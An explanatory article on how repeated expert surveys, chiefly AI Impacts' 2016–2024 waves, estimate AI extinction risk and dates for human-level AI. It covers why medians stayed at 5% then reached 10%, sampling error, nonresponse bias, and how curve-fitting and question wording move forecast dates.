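# How expert estimates of AI risk and AI timelines change between surveys, and what an unchanged median means

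## What repeated expert surveys measure

Expert surveys on artificial intelligence ask for estimates of things nobody has observed yet, such as the year in which machines will outdo human workers or the probability that advanced AI ends in catastrophe. Several groups have asked the same questions more than once, so their answers can be compared over time. The best-known result comes from AI Impacts, which asked AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 how good or bad the long-run effect of very advanced AI would be. Each time, the median respondent put 5% on "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2016 the field's most prominent achievement was a program that played Go. By the 2023 survey, chatbots had passed professional exams, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4 among the events of the year before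 the survey.

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median answer to a closely related question, about the chance of extinction or something similarly bad, rose from 5% in 2023 to 10%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

Each median comes from a new sample of people, and the 5% in 2016 and the 10% in 2024 are answers to different questions. The medians alone therefore don't show that experts were unmoved by AI progress while the figure stayed flat, or that they changed their minds when it reached 10%.

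### Who asks, and whom

AI Impacts, a research organization that Katja Grace co-founded, has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly the same questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute collects forecasts from AI experts and from superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys a standing group, and its reports, such as *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, compare the median expert's forecasts with the median superforecaster's.

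A wave is one round of a survey that researchers repeat with the same or nearly the same questions. What researchers can learn by comparing waves depends on whether they survey new respondents each time (a repeated cross-section) or the same people (a panel).

The AI Impacts survey is a repeated cross-section. For each wave the organization writes to researchers who recently published at leading machine-learning venues, two of them in 2022 and six from 2023 on. Some of these people have presumably answered before, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges, but the headline medians do not follow anyone from one wave to the next. (In 2022 AI Impacts did re-contact everyone who had completed its 2016 survey or a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues. It kept that "matched panel" separate from the main sample.)

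An unchanged median doesn't show whether individual researchers changed their minds. If two cross-sections six years apart both give a median of 5%, perhaps nobody revised their estimate, or perhaps every researcher from the first wave doubled theirs while many newcomers arrived with low ones. A median can also rise without anyone revising their estimate, if the people who leave the pool are less worried than the people who stay. The pool does shift. Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the 2024 wave think staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues that supply the names. The move from two venues to six seems less of a concern, since Grace and colleagues found no notable effect on opinion.

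A panel gets around this. A revision is the change in an estimate from one wave to the next, and with a panel one can see each person's revision, count how many people moved, and notice when moves up and moves down cancel out. It also needs fewer people to detect a change in the average. If *n* people answer in each wave, answers have the same spread σ both times, and a person's two answers correlate at ρ, then the variance of the change in the mean is

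2σ²(1 − ρ) / *n*

If two surveys use independent samples of the same size, the correlation ρ between their answers is zero. If the same panel answers both surveys and its members mostly keep their relative positions, with ρ = 0.8 for example, the variance of the estimated change is a fifth as large. This is because lasting differences between more worried and more optimistic respondents cancel out when each person's first answer is subtracted from their second.

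Panels also have problems. Members drop out, perhaps not at random. Those who stay may anchor on their last answer, keeping their new one too close to it. And a panel recruited in 2016 contains nobody who entered the field because of ChatGPT. A cross-section is better for finding out what publishing AI researchers think now, but it is a poor way to find out whether experts changed their minds, which is what people usually want to learn from it.

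### Two milestones that sound alike

Much of the AI Impacts survey is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as the point "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether HLMI is feasible, not whether anyone has adopted it.

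Full automation of labor is the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition has the same exemption for jury members and the same emphasis on feasibility. AI Impacts asks a separate group of respondents about this milestone.

The definitions of HLMI and full automation of labor describe nearly the same event, since machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Yet in 2023 the forecast for full automation was about seventy years later than the one for HLMI. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why, but they point to some differences in how the questions were asked. Only the HLMI question includes the instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Before estimating full automation, respondents have to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople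 and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last automated, which may well make full automation seem further off.

A date means little without the name of its milestone, and even the name is not always enough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, defines HLMI as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. It sets a much lower bar because it uses "most" instead of "every" and requires machines only to match a typical worker, not to beat all workers on quality and price.

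### Two questions about catastrophe

The 5% of 2016 and the 10% of 2024 belong to two different questions, both of which AI Impacts still uses.

In the older one, the outcome question, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five possible long-run impacts on humanity overall. The best is "extremely good", which the survey illustrates with fast-growing human flourishing, and the worst is "extremely bad", which it illustrates with human extinction. The other three are "on balance good", "on balance bad" and, between those two, "more or less neutral".

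AI Impacts added the extinction question in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) to clarify what people meant by "extremely bad". Respondents give the probability that advances in AI will lead to human extinction, or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

| | Outcome question | Extinction question |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 2016 | 2022 |
| Assumes that HLMI will exist | Yes | No |
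| Event | An "extremely bad" long-run impact | Extinction, or equally permanent and severe disempowerment |
| Form of the answer | 100% divided over five outcomes | A single probability |
| Median in 2023 | 5% | 5% |
| Mean in 2023 | 9% | 16.2% |

The last two rows, from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), are the best argument against treating the two as interchangeable. Their means are far apart even though their medians agree and the respondents came from the same pool in the same wave.

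The gap is also in the wrong direction, because the outcome question should draw higher numbers than the extinction question but has a lower mean. First, the outcome question asks respondents to assume that HLMI exists. Someone who thinks HLMI has an 80% chance of ever existing, sees a 5% chance of extinction if it does, and sees no danger from lesser AI should give at least 5% on the outcome question and 4% on the extinction question. Second, "extremely bad" is a broader category, since a person could count a permanent worldwide dictatorship as extremely bad without calling it the disempowerment of the species. My best guess is that the format is responsible, because people may give a bigger number when they fill in a single blank than when they fill in one of five boxes that must add up to 100.

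Combining answers to the outcome question and the extinction question into one series can show changes that never happened. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9% on the outcome question and rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%, on the extinction question. Comparing the 2022 outcome mean with the 2023 extinction mean would suggest that worry rose by 2.2 percentage points, which neither question shows. The median on the outcome question was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median on the extinction question was 5% in 2022 and 2023, and 10% in 2024. There is no extinction figure for 2016.

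Smaller changes of wording matter too. In 2022, another random group answered a question about extinction or disempowerment through "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". This event is narrower than the general one, so its probability cannot be higher, yet the median was 10%, against 5% for the general version. AI Impacts suggests the cause is either noise or the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to find a specific story more believable than the broader claim that includes it. The same gap appeared in 2023, when about four times as many people answered the narrower version, which makes noise the less likely explanation. Either way, a change of wording can double the median from 5% to 10% within a single wave.

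Surveying a different audience can change the median far more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an adapted extinction question that organizers asked people attending an event on the subject at Harvard. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range. The respondents had chosen to attend, the question had an added qualifier, and they picked from ranges instead of writing a number, so the result is not evidence that AI researchers had changed their estimates.

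### How a median stands still

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of respondents. The example below uses five invented respondents in two survey waves.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 5% | 7.6% |
| Second wave | 1% | 2% | 5% | 25% | 50% | 5% | 16.6% |

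Two of the five people, D and E, have become much more worried. The mean has more than doubled, and the share of people who give at least 25% has risen from none to two in five. The median has not changed because D and E were already above it, and raising an estimate that is already above the median does not move the median.

If only C's estimate changes from the first wave, rising from 5% to 10%, the median doubles but the mean rises only from 7.6% to 8.6%. Someone reporting only the median would describe the first change as stability and the second as a dramatic shift, although opinion moved far more in the first.

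On the outcome question, the median stayed at 5% while the mean went from 9% in 2016 to 14% in 2022 and back to 9% in 2023. The median can also jump when only a few answers change. People tend to answer in round numbers, so it can stay at 5% for years and then move straight to 10%. In the 2024 wave, according to Portfolio, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% across the three versions of the extinction question, which is just enough to put the median there.

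The mean is the probability you get by giving every respondent's answer equal weight. A few people who answer 90% can raise it considerably, and some of them may have misread the question. The median is steadier and describes a typical respondent, but it doesn't show how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. Both are worth asking for, along with the share of respondents who answered above some fixed level.

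The HLMI dates are calculated differently. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. Everyone's whole curve affects the average, so the reported year behaves more like a mean than a median, and it is wrong to quote the 2023 result as "the median researcher expects HLMI by 2047".

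### Points and log-odds

The size of a change in an estimate depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Moves from 5% to 10% and from 50% to 55% are both 5 percentage points, but the first doubles the probability and the second raises it by only a tenth.

Odds bring out the difference. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so 5% is 1 to 19 and 10% is 1 to 9. Going from one to the other multiplies the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. Going from 50% to 55% multiplies them by about 1.2. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

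log-odds(*p*) = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is −2.94 for 5% and −2.20 for 10%, a change of about 0.75. Moving from 50% to 55% changes the log-odds by only 0.20, and someone starting at 50% would have to move to about 68% to match the 0.75. Moving from 0.1% to 1% is a change of less than one percentage point, but 2.3 in log-odds.

Log-odds suit revisions because of how Bayes' rule updates a probability on new evidence. The rule multiplies the odds of an event by the probability of seeing the evidence if the event is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event is not. In log-odds this multiplication becomes addition, so the same evidence moves a person the same distance wherever they start. A person who goes from 5% to 10% has updated as if they saw evidence about twice as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one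 that isn't.

Percentage points are still useful for weighing expected harm, because the step from 50% to 55% adds as much as the step from 5% to 10%. Log-odds also become infinite at 0% and 100%. In 2022 a quarter of respondents put exactly 0% on the "extremely bad" outcome, so averaging individual log-odds across that sample would require replacing the zeros with some small number, and the result would depend heavily on which number was chosen.

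## The AI Impacts estimates of extinction risk, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts has asked four samples of machine-learning researchers its questions about catastrophe, and the headline medians were, in order, 5%, 5%, 5% and 10%. The significance of the rise to 10% depends on who answered each survey and how many of their answers were already close to 10%.

### The four samples

In 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large general conferences on machine learning. In 2023 it added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the journal JMLR, and it kept all six venues for 2024. It takes the names from the previous year's papers, so a researcher who first published in 2024 could not have been in the 2024 sample.

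| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month of survey | – | June to August | October | December |
| Venues | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Invitations | 1,634 | about 4,270 | about 18,500 | 19,874 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) |
| Versions of the extinction question | none | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The 2023 figure for invitations comes from dividing the 2,778 respondents by the 15% response rate that AI Impacts gives in its FAQ.

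AI Impacts published the 2024 results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2024 risk figures below come from a press report in Portfolio, not from the paper itself. The report leaves some things out, including any 2024 result for the outcome question. According to Portfolio, 2,052 people replied, and AI Impacts dropped 472 of them, nearly a quarter, because it had invited them by mistake, which left 1,580. If mistaken invitations were about as common among the people who never replied, the response rate among the people it meant to invite was still around 10%.

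In 2023, 2,704 of the 2,778 respondents answered the outcome question. AI Impacts also randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. About half got the general version, a quarter got a version about human inability to control advanced AI, and a quarter got the general version limited to the next 100 years. In 2022, only about 150 people answered the general version and about 160 answered the version about inability to control AI.

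| Wave | Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Outcome | up to 352 | 5% | 9% | under half |
| 2022 | Outcome | up to 738 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2022 | Extinction, general | about 150 | 5% | 15.7% | under half |
| 2022 | Extinction, loss of control | about 160 | 10% | – | at least half |
| 2023 | Outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 37.8% |
| 2023 | Extinction, general | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 41.2% to just under half |
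| 2023 | Extinction, loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51.4% |
| 2023 | Extinction, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41.2% to just under half |
| 2024 | Extinction, general | about 750 | 10% | 18.3% | at least half |
| 2024 | Extinction, all three versions | 1,489 | 10% | 18.2% | 51% |

The entries "under half" and "at least half" follow from the medians. If the middle answer is 5%, fewer than half of the answers can be 10% or more. The figure "about 750" for 2024 assumes that AI Impacts again gave the general version to half the respondents.

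For 2023, Grace and colleagues report that 41.2% to 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question version, put the risk at 10% or more. The 51.4% must come from the loss-of-control version, the only one with a median of 10%, and the 41.2% from one of the other two. The news site IFLScience quotes a passage from the study with the wording "greater than 10 percent chance", whereas the abstract has "at least". The abstract must be right, because if 51.4% had answered above 10%, their version's median would have been above 10% too.

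### What moved while the median stayed at 5%

The median answer to the outcome question was 5% in three consecutive surveys, but other parts of the distribution changed considerably over those seven years. By AI Impacts' count, the share of respondents who put at least 50% on "extremely bad" rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022.

A fairly small group of very pessimistic respondents could account for most of the 2022 rise in the mean, from 9% to 14%. Suppose the extra 6 in every 100 who gave very high answers would once have answered 10% and now answer 70%. That change alone would raise the mean by 3.6 percentage points, out of the total rise of 5.

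The 2022 survey also came close to a median of 10% instead of 5%. That year 48% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 10%. If another 2 in every 100 had done so, the median would have been 10%, and newspapers could have reported a doubling in 2022. The margin of error on the 48% was 3.6 percentage points even if all 738 respondents answered the question, so a second sample from the same pool could easily have had a median of 10%.

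In 2023 the share fell ten points to 37.8%, and the newspapers would have had to report a halving. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about four points between samples of these sizes.

The median in 2022 was 5%, but only about 27% of respondents gave an answer above 0% and below 10%. A quarter gave 0%, and nearly half gave 10% or more. The median fell between these two groups because neither included half of the respondents.

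The medians for some of the other options on the outcome question also changed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first wave, gives the medians for all five options, which can be compared with the 2023 results.

| | Extremely good | On balance good | More or less neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 median | 20% | 25% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
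| 2023 median | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| 2023 mean | 23% | 29% | 21% | 18% | 9% |

The medians don't add up to 100% because each column's median can come from a different respondent. The median for "extremely good" halved between 2016 and 2023, while the median for "on balance bad" rose from 10% to 15%. Respondents as a group had become gloomier about HLMI, although the median for the worst outcome had not changed.

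Still, most of the respondents whose answers produced the 5% median were not pessimists. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought HLMI was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked a similar but not identical question in their survey, and the median answer was 2% rather than 5%. Estimates may really have dipped between 2016 and 2022. The difference may also reflect the wording or the sample, since small changes can move people who think in steps of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% from one step to the next.

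### The sampling error of a median

A margin of error for a median is easiest to work out in terms of people. Suppose exactly half of the researchers in the pool would answer 10% or more. In a random sample of *n* of them the share who do so will differ a little from one half, with a standard error of 0.5/√*n*. About 95% of samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the true share, so the margin is

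0.98 / √*n*

In 2023, 1,321 people answered the general extinction question. When their answers are ranked from lowest to highest, the median is answer 661. The margin of error is 2.7 percentage points of respondents, or 36 people, on either side, so the median for the whole pool lies, with 95% confidence, between answers 625 and 697.

The probabilities of extinction that this interval covers depend on what those 73 people wrote. If all of them wrote 5%, the interval runs from 5% to 5% and the median looks exact. If some wrote 5% and the rest wrote 10%, the interval runs from 5% to 10%, and the sample isn't enough to tell which of the two is the pool's median. When answers clump like this, reporting the median as "5%, plus or minus 1%" doesn't make sense.

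The spread of the whole sample is much wider than any of this. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares AI systems' answers to the general question with those of the researchers surveyed in 2023, and reports a standard deviation of 23.0 percentage points for the researchers' answers. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers run from 0% to 70%.

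The median for the general version was far less certain in 2022 than in 2023. With about 150 answers, the margin of error is 8 percentage points of respondents either way, so the true median could have been anywhere between the 42nd and 58th percentiles of the answers. This makes it hard to rely on the claim that the median extinction estimate stayed at 5% from 2022 to 2023. It may have, but if somewhat more than 42% of the 2022 sample gave 10% or more, the pool's median that year could also have been 10%.

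### How few answers double the headline

With 1,321 answers the median becomes 10% once 661 of them are 10% or higher. If *m* people already give at least 10%, then

661 − *m*

more have to cross the line. The lowest share that Grace and colleagues report for any version in 2023 is 41.2%, which would be 544 people. So at most 117 people had to raise their answer for the headline to double, which is under 9% of the sample. At the other extreme, it could have taken one.

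The true number is probably well short of 117. Catastrophe within 100 years is a narrower event than catastrophe at any time, and people asked about the 100-year version gave slightly lower answers on average (14.4%, against 16.2% for the general version). The 41.2% therefore more likely belongs to the 100-year version, and the figure for the general version would then be higher. The individual answers are public on OSF, a research data repository, so anyone can replace this range with an exact count.

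Those people wouldn't have to change their minds by much, either. If 117 respondents all changed their answers from 5% to 10%, the median would double, but the mean would rise by only 117 × 5 / 1,321, or about 0.4 percentage points, from 16.2% to 16.6%.

A few different answers would have reversed the 2024 result just as easily. Across the three versions, 51% of 1,489 people gave at least 10%, which is about 15 people more than half. If those 15 had answered 5% instead, the pooled median would have fallen below 10%. The margin of error for a sample of that size is 2.5 percentage points, so the share of the pool who would give 10% or more could be slightly under half.

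### Whether opinion rose between 2023 and 2024

None of this shows that nothing happened, and the other figures give some idea of whether opinion shifted more broadly.

Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents in 2024 answered 10% or more, across the three versions of the question combined. This should be compared with the combined share for 2023. That year, 51.4% of the 661 people who were given the loss-of-control version answered 10% or more. The share for each of the other two versions was between 41.2% and just under 50%, and at least one was exactly 41.2%. The combined share for 2023 was therefore between 44% and 48%, so the rise to 2024 was between 3 and 7 percentage points, assuming that AI Impacts used the versions in the same proportions both times.

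For a difference between two samples the margin of error is

0.98 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

which for 2,637 and 1,489 people is 3.2 percentage points. If the true rise is near 3 points, the luck of the draw could account for all of it. If it is near 7, luck is a very poor explanation.

The means point the same way, but not conclusively. The mean pooled over the three versions rose from 16.6% to 18.2%, an increase of 1.6 percentage points with a margin of error of about 1.5 (using the 2023 spread of answers for both years). The mean for the general version alone rose by 2.1 points, with a margin of error also of about 2.1 if half the 2024 respondents answered that version. Both increases are at the edge of what statisticians usually count as detectable.

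If the rise in the mean is real, people moving from 5% to 10% can't explain all of it. About 555 people would have had to move to raise the 2023 mean by 2.1 points, and the share at or above 10% would then be over 80%. Some of the rise may have come from more answers of 25% or higher, which 26% of respondents gave in 2024.

Answers to a separate question also suggest that something changed. AI Impacts asks which global rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, and according to Portfolio the share who chose "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. That answer does not depend on how people round small probabilities, and chance would not often produce such a rise in samples this large. It was hardly a general turn against AI, though, since 34% still wanted faster progress in 2024, the same share as wanted slower progress.

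Experts probably became more worried between the two waves, but by far less than "doubled" suggests. In log-odds, the median for the general version of the question rose by 0.75 and the mean by about 0.15.

The loss-of-control version of the question had already produced a median of 10% twice. In 2023, 51.4% of the people who got that version gave at least 10%, practically the same as the 51% for all three versions a year later.

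In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania concludes instead from the 2024 results that "the field can't agree on anything". A quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter gave 25% or more. His conclusion goes a bit far, because three quarters of respondents put the chance of extinction or something similar at 1% or more, so they agree that it isn't negligible. But he is right that the disagreement is large. Even the middle half of the answers ranges from 1% to 25%, a factor of 25, and the difference between 5% and 10% is small by comparison.

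### People who did not answer

All of these margins are valid only if the researchers who reply are like those who don't. The response rate has fallen with every wave, from 21% in 2016 to 10% in 2024. When AI Impacts posted its 2023 summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that, with a 15% response rate, the result might mostly reflect who chose to take part.

Grace and colleagues checked for nonresponse bias in 2023 by comparing response rates across groups of researchers, and found that most groups replied at similar rates. This is reassuring about traits that can be looked up for people who didn't reply, but it helps less with how worried they are about AI, which matters most here and can't be looked up.

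A fairly small response bias could produce the whole rise. Suppose that in both years 46% of the pool would have given at least 10%, and that in 2023 these worried researchers were as likely to reply as the others. If about 11% of the worried researchers and about 9% of the others replied in 2024, 51% of the sample would give at least 10%, even if nobody in the pool had changed their mind.

A difference like that could explain the published rise only if it were new in 2024. If worried researchers had always been more likely to reply, both years' figures would be too high, but the change between them would be roughly right. There is also no particular reason to think worried researchers became more likely to reply. They may have tired of surveys faster than their colleagues, in which case the true rise was larger than the published one.

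Surveys of other samples are of limited help in checking this. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. Someone can put 10% on extinction and still worry more about something more likely or sooner, so this result is weak evidence that AI Impacts reached an unusually anxious group. AI Impacts' own respondents seem to think this way. In 2024, 83% of them thought AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while only 46% thought so of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

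## Forecast dates for human-level AI, 2016 to 2026

In AI Impacts' surveys, forecasts of human-level AI have changed much more than the median estimate of the risk of catastrophe. In the 2016 wave, the combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of being feasible by 2061. In the December 2024 wave, that year was 2042. The forecast for full automation of labor has changed more, moving later and then earlier.

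| Wave | HLMI, 50% chance by | Years away | Full automation, 50% chance by | Years away | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 or 2138 | 120 or 122 | 75 or 77 |
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 | 2164 | 142 | 104 or 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 | 56 |

The dates for 2016 to 2023 come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 from Portfolio. Two of them differ slightly between publications. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) gives that year's HLMI forecast as 2059, while the later paper gives 2060. This is probably rounding, since the paper also describes the forecast as 37 years away. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives the 2016 forecast for full automation as 122 years away, or 2138, while the later paper gives 2136.

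The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, but the wait shrank from 45 years to 37, so opinion may have changed more than the date did. That depends on how respondents pictured progress in 2016. Someone who expected HLMI around 2061 because there was a long list of problems to solve, and who then saw researchers solve them on schedule, would have kept the same date. Someone who thought a breakthrough equally likely in any year would still have expected a 45-year wait after six years without one, so their date should have moved to 2067. If many respondents thought this way, they must have come to believe a breakthrough was more likely each year for the date to stay near 2060.

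The big change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when the forecast date moved 13 years earlier in 14 months. It moved another 5 years earlier in the next 14 months. The slowdown is milder relative to the time remaining until that date, which shrank by over a third in the first period and by a quarter in the second. The year by which HLMI had a 10% chance moved much less, from 2029 to 2027.

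Respondents' expectations of what would follow HLMI also changed little, even though their forecasts for HLMI itself moved more than a decade earlier. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty years. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession stayed at 10% for two years after HLMI and rose from 50% to 60% for thirty years after.

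The steady 5% on the outcome question is less strange given that the question isn't about when HLMI will arrive. A researcher who moves their forecast from 2060 to 2047 has a reason to raise the 5% only if they think an earlier arrival is more dangerous, for instance because it leaves less time to prepare.

### From three answers to one date

No respondent wrote "2047". AI Impacts calculates the date from the three pairs of a year and a probability that each person gives.

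Half the respondents get the fixed-probabilities framing and say in how many years the chance of HLMI will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get the fixed-years framing and say how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years.

AI Impacts then fits a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a curve *F*(*t*) that starts at 0% today and climbs towards 100%, with two adjustable numbers, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*. The fitting program picks the values that make the squared misses as small as possible:

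Σ ( *pᵢ* − *F*(*tᵢ*; *k*, *θ*) )², summed over the person's three points

Next comes the average of all *n* people's curves, year by year:

*F̄*(*t*) = (1/*n*) Σ *Fⱼ*(*t*)

The last step is to find the year in which this average reaches 50%. Suppose three people's curves are at 90%, 45% and 15% in 2047. The average is 50%, so 2047 becomes the forecast date, even though only one of the three thinks HLMI is more likely than not to arrive by then.

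A few enormous answers would dominate a simple average of the years. In 2023, people who were asked how many years it would take for full automation to become 50% likely gave a median answer of 70 years and a mean of about 784,000.

The two framings produce different dates. When AI Impacts asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20. When it asked for the chance of HLMI within a given number of years, the median answer was 30% for 20 years and reached 50% only for 40 years. After fitting and averaging the curves, Grace and colleagues found a 50% chance within 17 years for the fixed-probabilities group and within 34 years for the fixed-years group. Had they published the two results separately, the 2023 date would have been 2040 or 2057.

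That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year fall between the 2022 and 2023 waves. But AI Impacts combined the framings in both waves, so the framing effect can't by itself have produced the fall. Even the group with the longer estimate in 2023 gave 34 years, less than the 37 years from both groups combined in 2022. Grace and colleagues also compared the two waves using only the fixed-probabilities framing, with a test that limits the influence of extreme answers. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one they found about once in 10,000 times for HLMI and about once in 200 times for full automation.

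### How much the method matters

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed the individual answers to the 2023 survey, varying one step of the calculation at a time. Ben Weinstein-Raun, a co-author of the survey paper, presented the work in December 2024 in AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, along with open-source code for repeating the calculation.

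The gamma curve fit many individuals' answers poorly. It has two adjustable parameters, so it can pass through two points but generally not three, and the poor fits tend to be close to two points and far from the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. That difference is small in squared error, but it changes the odds by a factor of several hundred. Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits extremely poor. He tried a different measure of error, and then more flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly. The combined forecast barely changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

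Adamczewski's choice of average made more difference. He took the median of everyone's probabilities in each year instead of the mean, which gives a more confident forecast, with less chance of very early or very late arrival. But for HLMI and full automation taken separately, the 50% year stayed very close to the published one. He has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it partly because it gives the same answer whether one combines years or probabilities.

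He also considered averaging the log-odds, but too many respondents' curves sit at 0% or 100% for that to work. Capping the extreme values avoids this problem. For these data, the ordinary mean gives roughly the same result as averaging the log-odds after raising everything below about 10% to 10% and lowering everything above about 90% to 90%, which shows how little the ordinary mean responds to extreme values.

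The date depends most on how one treats the two milestones, HLMI and full automation. Adamczewski regards them as two wordings of one question, so he pooled the answers with equal weight. The pooled forecast reaches 50% probability in 2073.

| What changes | Effect on the 50% year |
|---|---|
| Type of curve, or measure of error (2023) | Minimal |
| Median instead of mean, each milestone separately (2023) | Very small |
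| Fixed-years instead of fixed-probabilities framing, HLMI (2023) | 17 years later |
| HLMI pooled with full automation instead of HLMI alone (2023) | 26 years later |
| Full automation instead of HLMI (2023) | 69 years later |
| From the 2016 wave to 2022, HLMI | 1 or 2 years earlier |
| From the 2022 wave to 2023, HLMI | 12 or 13 years earlier |
| From the 2023 wave to 2024, HLMI | 5 years earlier |

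The forecast dates vary less with the statistics used than between survey waves, and they vary most with the wording of the question. The trend is therefore better evidence than any single date. AI researchers gave earlier dates after 2022 on both questions, but whether they expect human-level AI in the 2040s depends on which question they answered.

The forecast date also depends on who responds. In all three surveys up to 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI sooner than those who took theirs in North America. AI Impacts found that the Asian-educated researchers responded to the 2023 survey at 84% of the overall rate, so a sample without this bias would have produced a somewhat earlier date.

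One more feature of the calculation explains why the date for full automation swings so much. When Adamczewski reran the published method on the 2023 answers, the forecast for HLMI reached 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. For full automation the years were 2051, 2110 (slightly earlier than the published 2116) and 2843. The curve for full automation is very flat, because a large group of respondents gives it almost no chance for centuries. On a flat curve a small change in probability moves the date a long way:

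change in date ≈ change in probability / slope of the curve

Between 20% and 50% probability, each additional percentage point moves the forecast date later by an average of about half a year for HLMI and two years for full automation. Between 50% and 80%, it moves the date by about two years for HLMI and 24 for full automation. The 48-year fall for full automation between 2022 and 2023 may therefore reflect no larger a change in opinion than the 13-year fall for HLMI. The rise in the full automation date from 2136 to 2164 between 2016 and 2022 could likewise come from a fairly small shift in the average. The early part of the forecast was much steadier. The year in which full automation reached a 10% chance was 2036 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2023 survey.

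### Why one group gives dates decades apart

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to the HLMI question or the full automation question, so the gap can't come from asking different kinds of people. The curve-fitting doesn't create the gap either, because it also appears in the raw answers. In 2023, the median raw answer for a 50% chance was 20 years away for HLMI and 70 years away for full automation.

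In 2024 the gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and full automation fell below sixty years for the first time, but only because both dates moved closer to the present. Full automation was about 2.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2016, 3.8 times in 2022, 3.9 times in 2023 and 4.1 times in 2024. Respondents are no nearer to treating the two as the same event, and Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey's researchers still don't know why.

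The HLMI question's instruction to rule out major disruptions to science can explain only part of the gap between the HLMI and full automation forecasts. In the fixed-years framing, respondents on average gave HLMI a 55% chance within 40 years and full automation a 25% chance within 50. If machines that can do every task can also do every job, and disruption alone explains the difference, then respondents must put the chance that science avoids a major disruption over those decades at about 45% (25 divided by 55) or less. It would be surprising if AI researchers in general were that pessimistic about wars and collapses but didn't reflect it in their other answers.

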